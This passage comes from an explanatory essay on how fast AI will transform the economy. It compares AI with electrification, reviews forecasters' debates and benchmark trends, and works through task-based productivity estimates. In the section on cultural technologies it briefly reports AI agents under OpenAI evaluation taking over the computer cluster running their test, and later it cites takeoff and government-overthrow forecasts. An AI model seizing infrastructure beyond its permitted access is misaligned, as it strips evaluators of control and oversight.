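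Another critic thinks electricity is the wrong comparison because AI is much harder to understand (Prospect, *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird*, 2025). This could lengthen the delay before AI matters, because a manager who can't tell where an AI system will fail has to pay someone to check its work. A factory owner in 1900 could measure what a motor did and rely on it to do the same the next day.

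Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated several of these points. They accept that AI companies use AI in their own research, but note that the companies have long done so, and expect its role to keep growing gradually. Alexander's side agrees that there will be no single moment of change but disagrees about how fast change will come. In a companion guide from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered the claim about record-breaking adoption by stressing again that much of it was shallow. They cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users had been using its more capable "reasoning" models on a typical day.

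Later that year, members of both camps published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built AGI much stronger than any system then available, and that such a system would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the decade. They therefore disagree mainly about whether such AI is coming soon.

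### Who does the complementary work?

Much of the delay in the historical cases came from complementary work, such as redesigning factories, training staff and changing laws, and people did all of it. Like the slowness of human research, this cause of delay applies to AI only as long as people do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their working time telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, so they think complementary work will grow. Alexander expects AI to take over most of that work.

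A simple formula shows how much would change if he is right:

*T = P ÷ s + R*

*T* is the total delay. *P* is the part that comes from work AI could do, *s* is how many times faster AI does it, and *R* is the part that AI can't speed up. Suppose the delay would be 40 years without AI, with *P* at 30 and *R* at 10. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the delay falls to 13 years. If *P* is 10 and *R* is 30, the same speedup reduces the delay to 31 years, and even an infinitely fast AI couldn't bring it below 30. So both sides could agree about how capable AI will be and still disagree about its impact, because they divide the delay between *P* and *R* differently.

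For electricity, *R* seems to have been large. Engineers understood the advantages of separate motors by about 1900, so a brilliant artificial engineer could have saved some years of trial and error, but it could not have sped up the wearing out of old buildings that were still usable. It might have lowered the price of power by designing better generators, though the utilities would still have needed politicians to let them expand.

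Unlike electricity, AI reaches users through computers and networks they already own, so a firm can start using it without putting up a building. A new firm can organise itself around AI from the beginning, as new factories did around electric motors. If AI is sufficiently better than the old way of working, established firms won't wait for their old systems to wear out, just as the owner in the earlier example would abandon his factory if a new one cost $5 an item to run.

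But David noticed one difference that could slow adoption. A firm's records and procedures don't decay as a building does, so the firm may never have to replace them. Some banks still run programs from the 1970s because they work and nobody wants to risk changing them. A capable AI might rewrite such a program in a day, but the bank would still have to decide to trust the new version.

### How fast are firms adopting AI?

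AI has gained users very quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in October 2025 Altman said that more than 800 million people were using it every week. People and firms are also paying for it. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). By August 2026 it was above $40 billion, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times). Axios gave a figure near $70 billion in September, but relied on unnamed sources. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had annualized revenue of more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026).

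Such growth is hard to reconcile with people using AI only casually. But the two companies' revenues, $40 billion and $65 billion, together equal only about 0.1 per cent of world output. In growth accounting, anything with so small a share has little effect unless it grows extremely fast. AI revenue has been growing that fast, which steam power never did. Revenue also leaves out whatever users gain beyond the price they pay.

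Firms as a whole have moved more slowly. The share of US firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years. Electric motors took ten years to go from a quarter to half of factory power. This comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because the Census Bureau counts firms that use AI for only one small task, while the electricity figures measure how much of the work motors did.

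McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports survey responses from firms, many of them large. Among those with yearly revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent were expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on their firm's earnings stayed at 37 per cent. We would expect this if firms were adding AI without reorganising their work, as factories once attached electric motors to the shafts their steam engines had turned. The result would also make sense if AI isn't very profitable to use, and we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

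The best evidence about where the gains are lost comes from programming, where AI is strongest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may have had little value, and some may have been held up while people reviewed it, tested it or decided what to build. Downloads didn't rise to match the extra releases, which suggests that demand for new software is also a limit.

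This result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, but the tools it describes mostly wrote code while people did the rest. Alexander's argument depends on what happens when AI also reviews, tests and decides, and AI companies are the most likely to try that first. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Nobody outside the company has checked this figure, and the amount of code is a measure of activity, like the one that rose much faster than releases.

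The share of tasks in which a person still has to intervene is a more useful figure for this dispute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's own agents completed successfully. So even at a company with strong reasons to automate its research, people were still doing part of the complementary work in September 2026. If that share falls quickly, the history of electrification will become a poor guide to AI companies, though it could remain a good guide to hospitals and courts for much longer.

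## Which past events is AI most like, and what has its record since 2021 shown?

A forecaster could compare AI with electric motors, but AI is also a kind of computer program, a large industry, a way of drawing on what people have written, and perhaps the second general intelligence to appear on Earth. Each of these classes gives a different forecast, and she can't tell from the base rates which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

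In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach advised choosing the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This works for insurers, who have data on millions of drivers. For AI, the broad classes have many members but little in common with AI, and the narrow ones have only one or two members.

In the 2021 debate, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI to Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and the evolution of humans, while Christiano preferred the agricultural and industrial revolutions, chess programs, ships and world output. Yudkowsky had listed most of these in a 2013 paper and concluded that they contradicted one another too much to be a guide, but both men kept using them. A better way to choose a precedent is to ask what cause it is supposed to share with AI, and whether AI has that cause.

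### Earlier machine learning

Christiano expected future progress in a field to resemble its past progress, so the best guide to future AI was AI up to now. Past and future progress share a cause, which is that companies hire researchers to improve the same products on much the same measures, and customers pay for the improvements. He also expected progress to become smoother as the field grew, because more people would be working to fill each gap.

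Yudkowsky's main counterexample, from the same field, was DeepMind's AlphaGo, which was far stronger than any earlier Go program. Christiano answered that too few people had been interested in computer Go to build programs of intermediate strength. He expected far fewer surprises like AlphaGo if investors put trillions of dollars into AI.

Yudkowsky also compared AI projects with people. He had heard that Steve Jobs could not find anyone 90 per cent as good as himself to take over Apple, although he could offer almost unlimited money. A successful founder had told Yudkowsky he would gladly pay $100 million for someone who could do 80 per cent of what he did. Billions of people share nearly the same design, yet the best seem to have no one close to them in ability. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect a handful of AI projects to be closer in ability than that.

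Ngo asked for evidence that Steve Jobs had looked hard for anyone besides Tim Cook, who did succeed him. Christiano thought AI's own test scores were a much closer match to future AI than founders' careers were. Gaps between products also tend to fill because engineers can study a rival's product, copy what works and improve it, which they can't do with a person like Jobs.

### The rise of human intelligence

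Yudkowsky and Bensinger gave most weight to one event, the evolution of human intelligence. A chimpanzee has roughly four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey, and a human has roughly four times as many as a chimpanzee. The first increase changed little, but the second led to mathematics and spacecraft. If machine intelligence has a similar threshold, developers could enlarge their systems many times with modest results before crossing it.

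Humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, so the human part covers 1.4 per cent of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. AI research was about 66 years old in 2021, so Alexander calculates that an equivalent step in AI would take 11 months. He calls the comparison forced, since the two histories need not run at the same relative speed.

Christiano objected that natural selection favoured whatever helped chimpanzees leave offspring rather than technological ability, so simple changes that would have improved that ability could go unused for a long time. Alexander compares this to a company that designs excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales leap from nothing to millions. AI companies try to make their systems useful, so Christiano expected them to make each easy improvement as they found it.

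Yudkowsky replied that natural selection didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected brains for chipping flint and outwitting rivals, and those brains could also design reactors. He inferred that a small change to a mind can sometimes make it capable in many fields at once, and that AI developers could come across such a change too. Christiano's argument explains why the human jump might not recur in AI, but it doesn't rule out such a change.

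The two camps also disagreed about what enabled humans to build spacecraft. In Tallinn's summary, catastrophists thought evolution had found the core of general reasoning, while gradualists thought human brains had only become good enough to accumulate culture, which then made spacecraft possible. The timing suggests that culture caused most of the later growth, because people had essentially modern brains for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. But the brain matters as well, since chimpanzees raised among people do not acquire advanced technical skills.

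Suppose, for illustration, that what a species can do equals *b × c*, where *b* is the quality of its brains and *c* is its stock of knowledge. Doubling *b* from 1 to 2 adds only 1 to the total if *c* is 1, but adds 1,000 if *c* is 1,000. Early humans had to build up *c* from almost nothing, but AI developers train their systems on a large share of everything people have written. A better AI brain could therefore matter much sooner than a better human brain did. The gradualist can answer that today's weaker systems learn from the same texts, so they should already show some of the benefit.

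### Farming and industry

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky about AI in 2008, before Christiano took over the gradualist side. Hanson expected AI to change the world as farming and industry had, through many inventions that each made others possible, rather than at a single moment.

But his precedents also point to very fast growth. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Farming sped up growth more than 200-fold, and industry sped it up another 60-fold. If AI caused a third change of similar size, the economy would double every one to three months.

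Hanson thought growth could speed up if machines did the work of people. Growth is limited partly by the supply of workers, and it takes about twenty years to raise a worker, while a factory could take only days to build a machine that does the same job. This reasoning applies to AI only if AI can do nearly all kinds of work, since otherwise the supply of people to do the rest would still limit growth. Hanson also expected the first such machines to be computer copies of human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning.

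The class has only two members, and they can support opposite forecasts. A forecaster who looks at how long each transition took will expect change to take centuries or decades, while one who looks at how much each raised the growth rate will expect an upheaval.

### Writing, print and markets

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies rather than with intelligent beings. Like those earlier technologies, large models let people use knowledge that others have gathered. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know about wheat, though none of them knows it all. Similarly, a language model gives each user a rough summary of what millions of people have written.

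On this view, AI could change society as deeply as print did, but people would decide much of the outcome by building institutions around it, as they did for print with libraries and editors. The effects would be similar because both technologies reorganise existing human knowledge. That is quite a good description of a chatbot that answers questions from its training data.

This class fits less well when an AI system takes many steps towards a goal without supervision. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) discusses a case in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Markets can also do damage that nobody planned, but libraries don't act on their own. A forecaster who uses this class needs to check how much of AI's work is giving people information and how much is acting.

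### Is AI too different for any precedent?

In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of AI, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer yes. They compare smarter-than-human AI with nuclear weapons and find that most of the differences make AI harder to manage. A bomb doesn't improve itself or make plans. Engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it, but nobody can do this for an AI system. A laboratory that makes one bomb can't deploy 100,000 copies a week later. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that analogies with past technologies "only apply in narrow ways".

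Some of these differences remove causes of past delay. If developers can copy a system at once, AI does not need the years of factory-building that kept atomic bombs scarce after 1945. But forecasters can't infer from a list of differences what will happen instead. The differences also weaken the comparison with human evolution, since early humans could not copy themselves quickly either.

According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history. A forecaster who had used the fastest past decline as an upper limit would have been wrong. Measuring AI's own trend would have worked better, as Farmer and Lafond recommended for solar modules.

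### Scaled up, or something new?

Shah thought most of the 2021 dispute depended on whether AGI would be ordinary AI scaled up or would need something as new as nuclear physics was in 1945. He saw no reason to think the brain was a different kind of thing from the neural networks of the time. Yudkowsky thought the brain was different, and that GPT-3 was not on a smooth path to AGI.

Developers in 2026 still start as OpenAI did with GPT-3, by training a large neural network to predict the next piece of a text. In a second stage, the model attempts problems, a grader scores its answers, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Since late 2024, developers have used this stage to teach models to reason at length before answering. Finally, they connect the model to other software so it can run programs or browse the web.

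None of these steps was a discovery on the scale of fission. Researchers had trained game-playing programs by trial and error for decades, and AlphaGo learned partly in this way. So far, Shah's guess looks better than Yudkowsky's. But developers did more than enlarge GPT-3. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best scores on its main index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The arrival of reasoning models probably explains much of the change, which suggests that an old idea applied at the right time can speed up progress.

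Yudkowsky can also answer that the test isn't over. If AGI still needs a missing part, the success of systems without that part is little evidence of how they will compare with a system that has it.

One reader of the 2021 logs compared this view to a steam locomotive without pistons. Workers can push it at walking pace, but once they fit the pistons, it accelerates to full speed. Measuring only its speed would have given them no warning. Another reader replied that steam engines did improve gradually. The first ones could only pump water, and decades passed before engineers built one that could move its own weight. Both descriptions are accurate, since a working engine can improve gradually even though it would produce no power without pistons.

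### Smooth totals and sudden jumps

Gradualists and catastrophists had already disagreed about which measurements to use. In the online discussion of the 2021 debate, one commenter pointed out that OpenAI's early models had mostly continued the existing trend in perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

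The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have worked out from the trend which abilities would appear at which perplexity, and that a small improvement might turn a toy into a useful tool. Yudkowsky called it a shell game to point at smooth curves when the abilities people care about had jumped. Christiano offered to forecast whatever measure Yudkowsky preferred, such as the number of jobs AI does or the money people pay for it.

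The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #197* that in late 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its models over time and proposed it as a way to track progress. Gwern's objection still applies, because a regulator who knows next year's perplexity can't tell from that figure alone what the system can do.

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes closer to measuring abilities. It combines results from many tests into one scale, so researchers can compare systems that were given different tests. The first four scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the last from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

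| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sudden break. Epoch changed its method in November and now gives Astra 169. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored five points higher about two months after Astra. At 14 points a year, that gain would take a little over four months, so Fable is roughly two months ahead of the trend, far less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI may be speeding up its own development, but they call the score just one data point. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI's next model matched Fable's score later that month.

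Progress on individual tests has been much less smooth. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading AI models scored 0.5 per cent, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, as the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

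The same model scored 99.9 per cent that day when the foundation ran it with different supporting software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The lower figure is fairer for comparing companies. A system's ability can therefore depend heavily on the software around it, so someone who tracks only the models may miss part of the progress.

A second example is the video game *Slay the Spire*, in which players build a deck of cards and plan many moves ahead. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its easiest setting. They also report that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and found that the models could not yet automate that work.

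A total can rise smoothly even when its parts jump. If AI's score on each of 100 tests jumped from zero to 100 per cent, one test a month, the average would rise by exactly one point a month for more than eight years. Epoch's method is more complicated than an average, but combining many tests smooths its index in much the same way.

The jumps are also weaker evidence against Christiano than they appear. Test designers look for tasks that people find easy and current AI fails, so scores often rise soon after a new test comes out. Christiano had predicted steady progress on things many people were already trying to improve, and few developers can have worked on ARC-AGI-3 before it existed. His broader forecast, that AI would become a giant industry before it transformed the world, has done well. OpenAI and Anthropic together now have annualized revenue of more than $100 billion.

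METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to relate to work. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates this length at about 3.5 minutes of human work for GPT-4 and about 214 minutes for GPT-5. By February 2026 the figure was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That is a 200-fold rise from GPT-4 in just under three years, or one doubling every four to five months.

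These figures have several limits. METR corrected its method in March 2026 and lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent. The figures are for tasks that a model completes half the time, which is not reliable enough for a manager to leave it unsupervised. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview but says that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. If progress sped up or slowed down after that, this chart would not reliably show it.

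### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky also made testable forecasts of whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16 per cent. Christiano gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

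In July 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's result was official. Willison (2025) reports in a blog post of the same name that both systems scored 35 points out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. Under Christiano's rules, the sixth problem usually counted as the hardest, so his 4 per cent forecast held up better than his 8 per cent one. According to a comment under the bet, he confirmed that he had lost.

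Yudkowsky had put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16 per cent and Christiano at 8 per cent, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky's view by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to one in Christiano's favour. Christiano initially suggested that readers apply the full ratio, but withdrew the suggestion because neither man had thought very carefully about the question. Both had also thought the event unlikely, so the result surprised Yudkowsky too.

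Christiano had written that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 per cent, and his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30 to perhaps 50 per cent. But he warned that the bet was a weak test of whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in proving theorems by machine.

That excuse was weaker by 2025. Several commenters had expected a specialised program to win the gold medal, perhaps by using brute-force algebra on the geometry problems. OpenAI instead used an experimental reasoning language model, a kind of system that more developers were working on than any other. According to OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools or internet access.

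Google's systems had already scored 28 points in 2024, enough for silver, as Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports. Each problem is worth seven points, so the gain from silver to gold was equivalent to one more problem. That modest gain changed the outcome of the bet from no to yes. The method changed more than the score did. The 2024 systems needed the problems translated into a formal language, while the 2025 system read them as the contestants did.

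### When AI does the research

We cannot tell from these results what will happen if AI takes over AI research, because both sides expected fairly ordinary progress until then. In 2021 the two men struggled to find anything to bet on. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay roughly on trend until AI abruptly changed it, so a decade of steady growth would not be evidence against his view.

Christiano argued that the handover of AI development from people to AI would be smooth. Suppose people double the ability of AI every year. An early AI working alone might need four years to do the same, its successor two, and a later one just one. At that point AI contributes as much as people do, and together they double its ability in six months, so progress has sped up without a sudden jump. By the time an AI could double it alone in a week, an earlier and slower version would already have taken over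 the work.

The conclusion follows only if the time AI needs falls step by step. A system like the locomotive without pistons makes no progress alone until someone supplies the last part. Yudkowsky also objected that the steps could be very short. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself may come before one that is excellent at it, but he saw no reason why "before" should mean five years instead of five days. Alexander sided with Christiano on this. Programmers were already using AI to write code faster, and he thought anyone who predicted a large gap later needed evidence for it.

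In his November 2026 lectures, Christiano said that progress would probably become much faster within a year or two as AI began to automate AI research. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slows down.

This forecast from the leading gradualist may not meet his own definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. At 2.8 per cent a year, output grows only about 12 per cent in four years. If AI caused output to double within a single year by 2028, no four-year doubling would have come first, so the takeoff would count as fast. Very powerful AI might exist for some time before it doubled output, but he now takes seriously a future much closer to the one Yudkowsky described. He had always given a fast takeoff about one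 chance in three.

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Many others then shortened their forecasts, according to Zvi in *AI #194*. He thought some had overreacted, and told his readers to prepare for great disruption in 2027 but also for a fairly normal 2029.

The remaining disagreement is narrower than it was in 2021. The researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about how likely AI is to improve itself so fast that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil puts the chance at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to one if it happens, and Erdil by at least 1.6 to one if it doesn't.

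## How should one forecast AI's impact, given all this?

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about what AI will be able to do by 2029. A finance minister would also want to know how AI will affect output and tax receipts, and economists have two main ways of estimating that. They can assume that AI will add about as much to growth as some earlier technology did. Or they can list the tasks people do at work, judge which ones AI can take over and how much that would save on each, and add up the savings.

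In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used both methods. Based on the history of electricity and computers, they estimated that AI would raise productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year over the next decade. Their task-based estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points, with a central estimate of 0.68. They put France's underlying productivity growth at 0.5 per cent a year, so most of these figures would more than double it, but the lowest would barely show up in the statistics.

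### Borrowing a number from history

The historical estimate is simply the difference between two growth rates. Output per hour in Europe grew by 1.8 per cent a year between 1899 and 1913, and by 3.1 per cent between 1921 and 1932, when factories were reorganising around electric motors, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. In the United States, it grew by 1.4 per cent a year between 1984 and 1995 and by 2.2 per cent between 1996 and 2007. Aghion and Bunel credit this difference of 0.8 percentage points to digital technology.

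They then assume that AI's effect will be comparable. The subtraction doesn't support this assumption, and it also counts the effects of everything else that happened in those years as effects of electricity and computers. David and Wright attributed only part of the American acceleration of the 1920s to electricity. If electricity also caused only part of the acceleration in Europe, say half, the upper estimate falls from 1.3 points to 0.65.

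The choice of baseline matters too. Growth slowed after both waves, to 1.4 per cent in Europe and 1.0 per cent in the United States. Measured against those slower years, the two waves added 1.7 and 1.2 percentage points. There is also a selection problem, because economists looking for a precedent pick technologies that are famous for speeding up growth and leave out those that had little effect on it.

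The timing is just as uncertain. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. Aghion and Bunel count the same interval from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, and infer that AI's gains are due in the next few years. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s, and counting from the first AI research in the 1950s would have put them in the 1980s.

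### Acemoglu's multiplication

The task-based estimate uses a method from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. For example, if bookkeeping makes up 2 per cent of a country's costs and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, the country can produce about 0.2 per cent more with the same resources. Like Fogel's social saving, the calculation leaves out gains from moving workers to more productive jobs.

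For AI, the calculation has four inputs:

*productivity gain = E × F × S × L*

*E* is the share of the economy made up of tasks that AI could affect. *F* is the fraction of those tasks for which AI would be worth its price. *S* is the saving in labour costs when a firm uses AI, and *L* is labour's share of the cost of the tasks. The gain is in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined.

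Aghion and Bunel give Acemoglu's inputs as 19.9, 23, 27 and 57 per cent. Multiplying the first two gives 4.6 per cent of the economy, and multiplying the other two gives an average cost saving of about 15.4 per cent. Multiplying those two results gives a gain of 0.7 per cent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The most quoted version of Acemoglu's calculation has an average saving of 14.4 per cent and a total gain of 0.66 per cent.

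The multiplication is simple, but the inputs are hard to know. The 23 per cent comes from a study that estimated how often American firms would find computer vision profitable at the prices of the time. Acemoglu applied that figure to AI in general and kept it constant for ten years. The 27 per cent is an average from two 2023 experiments, one with customer-service staff and one with people doing professional writing.

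Aghion and Bunel chose other studies. For *E* they used 60 per cent, from research on the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. For *F* they used 50 per cent, on the assumption that computing costs keep falling by 22 per cent a year. They raised *S* to 40 per cent by including an experiment with programmers, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was too narrow. They estimate a gain of 6.8 per cent over ten years, almost ten times Acemoglu's. The change in *E* multiplies the result by 3.0, the change in *F* by 2.2 and the change in *S* by 1.5.

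Even economists who use the same data can disagree about *E*. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, repeated the calculation for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, and found that 40 per cent of the economy was exposed, twice Acemoglu's figure. Arnon and Acemoglu both used ratings that sort tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do: none, up to half, 50 to 90 per cent, 90 to 99 per cent, or all of it. For convenience, the ratings also assign these groups scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

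According to Arnon, Acemoglu read these scores as percentages. He counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it, so he left out the middle group, which scored exactly 0.5. If Arnon is right, this reading left about half of the exposed economy out of the best-known forecast. Arnon put the middle group back and weighted each group by the middle of its original range.

### Why do the two methods disagree?

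Aghion and Bunel's two estimates differ partly because the historical one is for output per hour of work and the task-based one is for total factor productivity. When workers become more productive, firms usually buy more equipment for them, so output per hour rises more than total factor productivity. Anthropic, for example, estimated in November 2025 that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, but only 1.1 to growth in total factor productivity. The same conversion raises Aghion and Bunel's task-based estimate from 0.68 points to about 1.1, well inside their historical range.

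This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because they could have defended a central estimate almost anywhere in their range. Acemoglu's 0.07 becomes about 0.11, which is still far below the historical figures.

The rest of the gap comes from what each method counts. Growth in the 1920s included the benefits of assembly lines, new products and more careful hiring, as well as gains unrelated to electricity, so the historical method can overestimate AI's impact. The task method can underestimate it because it counts only the savings from doing existing work more cheaply. An economist who had applied it in 1900 would have counted the coal that electric motors saved but probably missed the redesign of factories, which produced most of the gains.

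### Trying inputs for 2026

Both papers are now partly out of date. The experiments behind Acemoglu's 27 per cent tested early tools, and AI systems can now do much longer tasks. Nobody has measured all four inputs for the systems of 2026, so the calculation below is only an illustration.

*S* is the hardest to update. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 user conversations would have taken without AI. Claude put the average at about 1.4 hours and the time saved at about 80 per cent. This probably overstates the saving, because Claude can't see the time people spend checking and correcting its work after the conversation ends. Most controlled experiments have found savings between 14 and 56 per cent, and at least one found that AI made people slower.

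Failures reduce the saving further. Anthropic later found that Claude, when used through other companies' software, succeeded at about 60 per cent of tasks under an hour and about 45 per cent of tasks over five hours, according to The Decoder. After accounting for failures, the company cut its estimate of 1.8 points by about half.

A small example shows how much reliability matters. Suppose a task takes a person 100 minutes alone and 20 minutes with AI. If AI fails, she has lost the 20 minutes and must still spend 100 doing the task herself. With a success rate of 60 per cent, the average time is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 120, or 60 minutes, so the saving is 40 per cent instead of 80. In general, if *p* is the success rate:

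*S = p − 0.2*

At a success rate of 20 per cent she saves nothing, and at 90 per cent she saves 70 per cent. The formula optimistically assumes that she notices every failure immediately and without effort.

The table starts from Acemoglu's inputs, changes them one at a time, and then changes them together. *L* stays at 57 per cent.

| Case | *E* | *F* | *S* | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
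| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Arnon's exposure | 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.4% |
| Cheaper AI | 19.9% | 50% | 27% | 1.5% |
| Larger savings | 19.9% | 23% | 40% | 1.0% |
| All three changes | 40% | 50% | 40% | 4.6% |
| Much more reliable AI | 60% | 80% | 70% | 19% |

The change in *F* makes the most difference of any single change, and *F* depends heavily on price. In the computer-vision study, the fraction of tasks worth automating after ten years was about 50 per cent if costs fell by a fifth each year and about 80 per cent if they halved each year. Falling prices also raise *S*. A firm that pays a worker $20 to process a form may switch when AI does it for $19.99, saving a cent a form at first. If AI's price then falls by 22 per cent a year while wages stay the same, the firm saves about $14 a form after five years.

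The last row shows why treating the inputs as separate is misleading. A more reliable system can do more tasks, is worth using for more of them, and saves more on each, so reliability raises the result in three ways. A forecaster who uses the task method still has to judge what AI will be able to do, and small differences in that judgement can lead to large differences in the forecast.

The formula also fails for very large changes. If AI did all work for nothing, *E*, *F* and *S* would all be 100 per cent and the gain would be 57 per cent. But machines that did every job for free could keep building more machines, so growth would not stop at 57 per cent. Anthropic partly avoids this by using logarithms. It counts an 80 per cent cut in time, which makes a task five times as fast, as ln 5, or 1.61, instead of 0.8. The two versions hardly differ for a 10 per cent cut, but for large cuts using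 logarithms can double the forecast.

### What the savings leave out

All these calculations start from work that people already do. A list of tasks from 1900 would not have included editing films or directing air traffic, so an economist using it could not have counted any benefit from the inventions that made those jobs possible. Arnon says his estimate omits new products, new tasks, changes in quality and any effect of AI on innovation.

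AI's effect on innovation could matter most. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) asks whether generative AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb raised output per hour while people were adopting it, and then growth returned to its old rate. A dynamo or a microscope can raise growth for much longer, because people use dynamos to build other inventions and microscopes to make discoveries.

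Suppose AI raises output by 5 per cent over ten years and then has no further effect. Or suppose it speeds up research enough to add half a percentage point to annual growth. After ten years, output would be about 5 per cent higher in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart by looking at total output. After fifty years, the gain would still be 5 per cent in the first case but 28 per cent in the second. Aghion and Bunel expect some effect of the second kind but do not estimate its size. They point out that an AI system can suggest millions of new materials, but somebody still has to test them in a laboratory.

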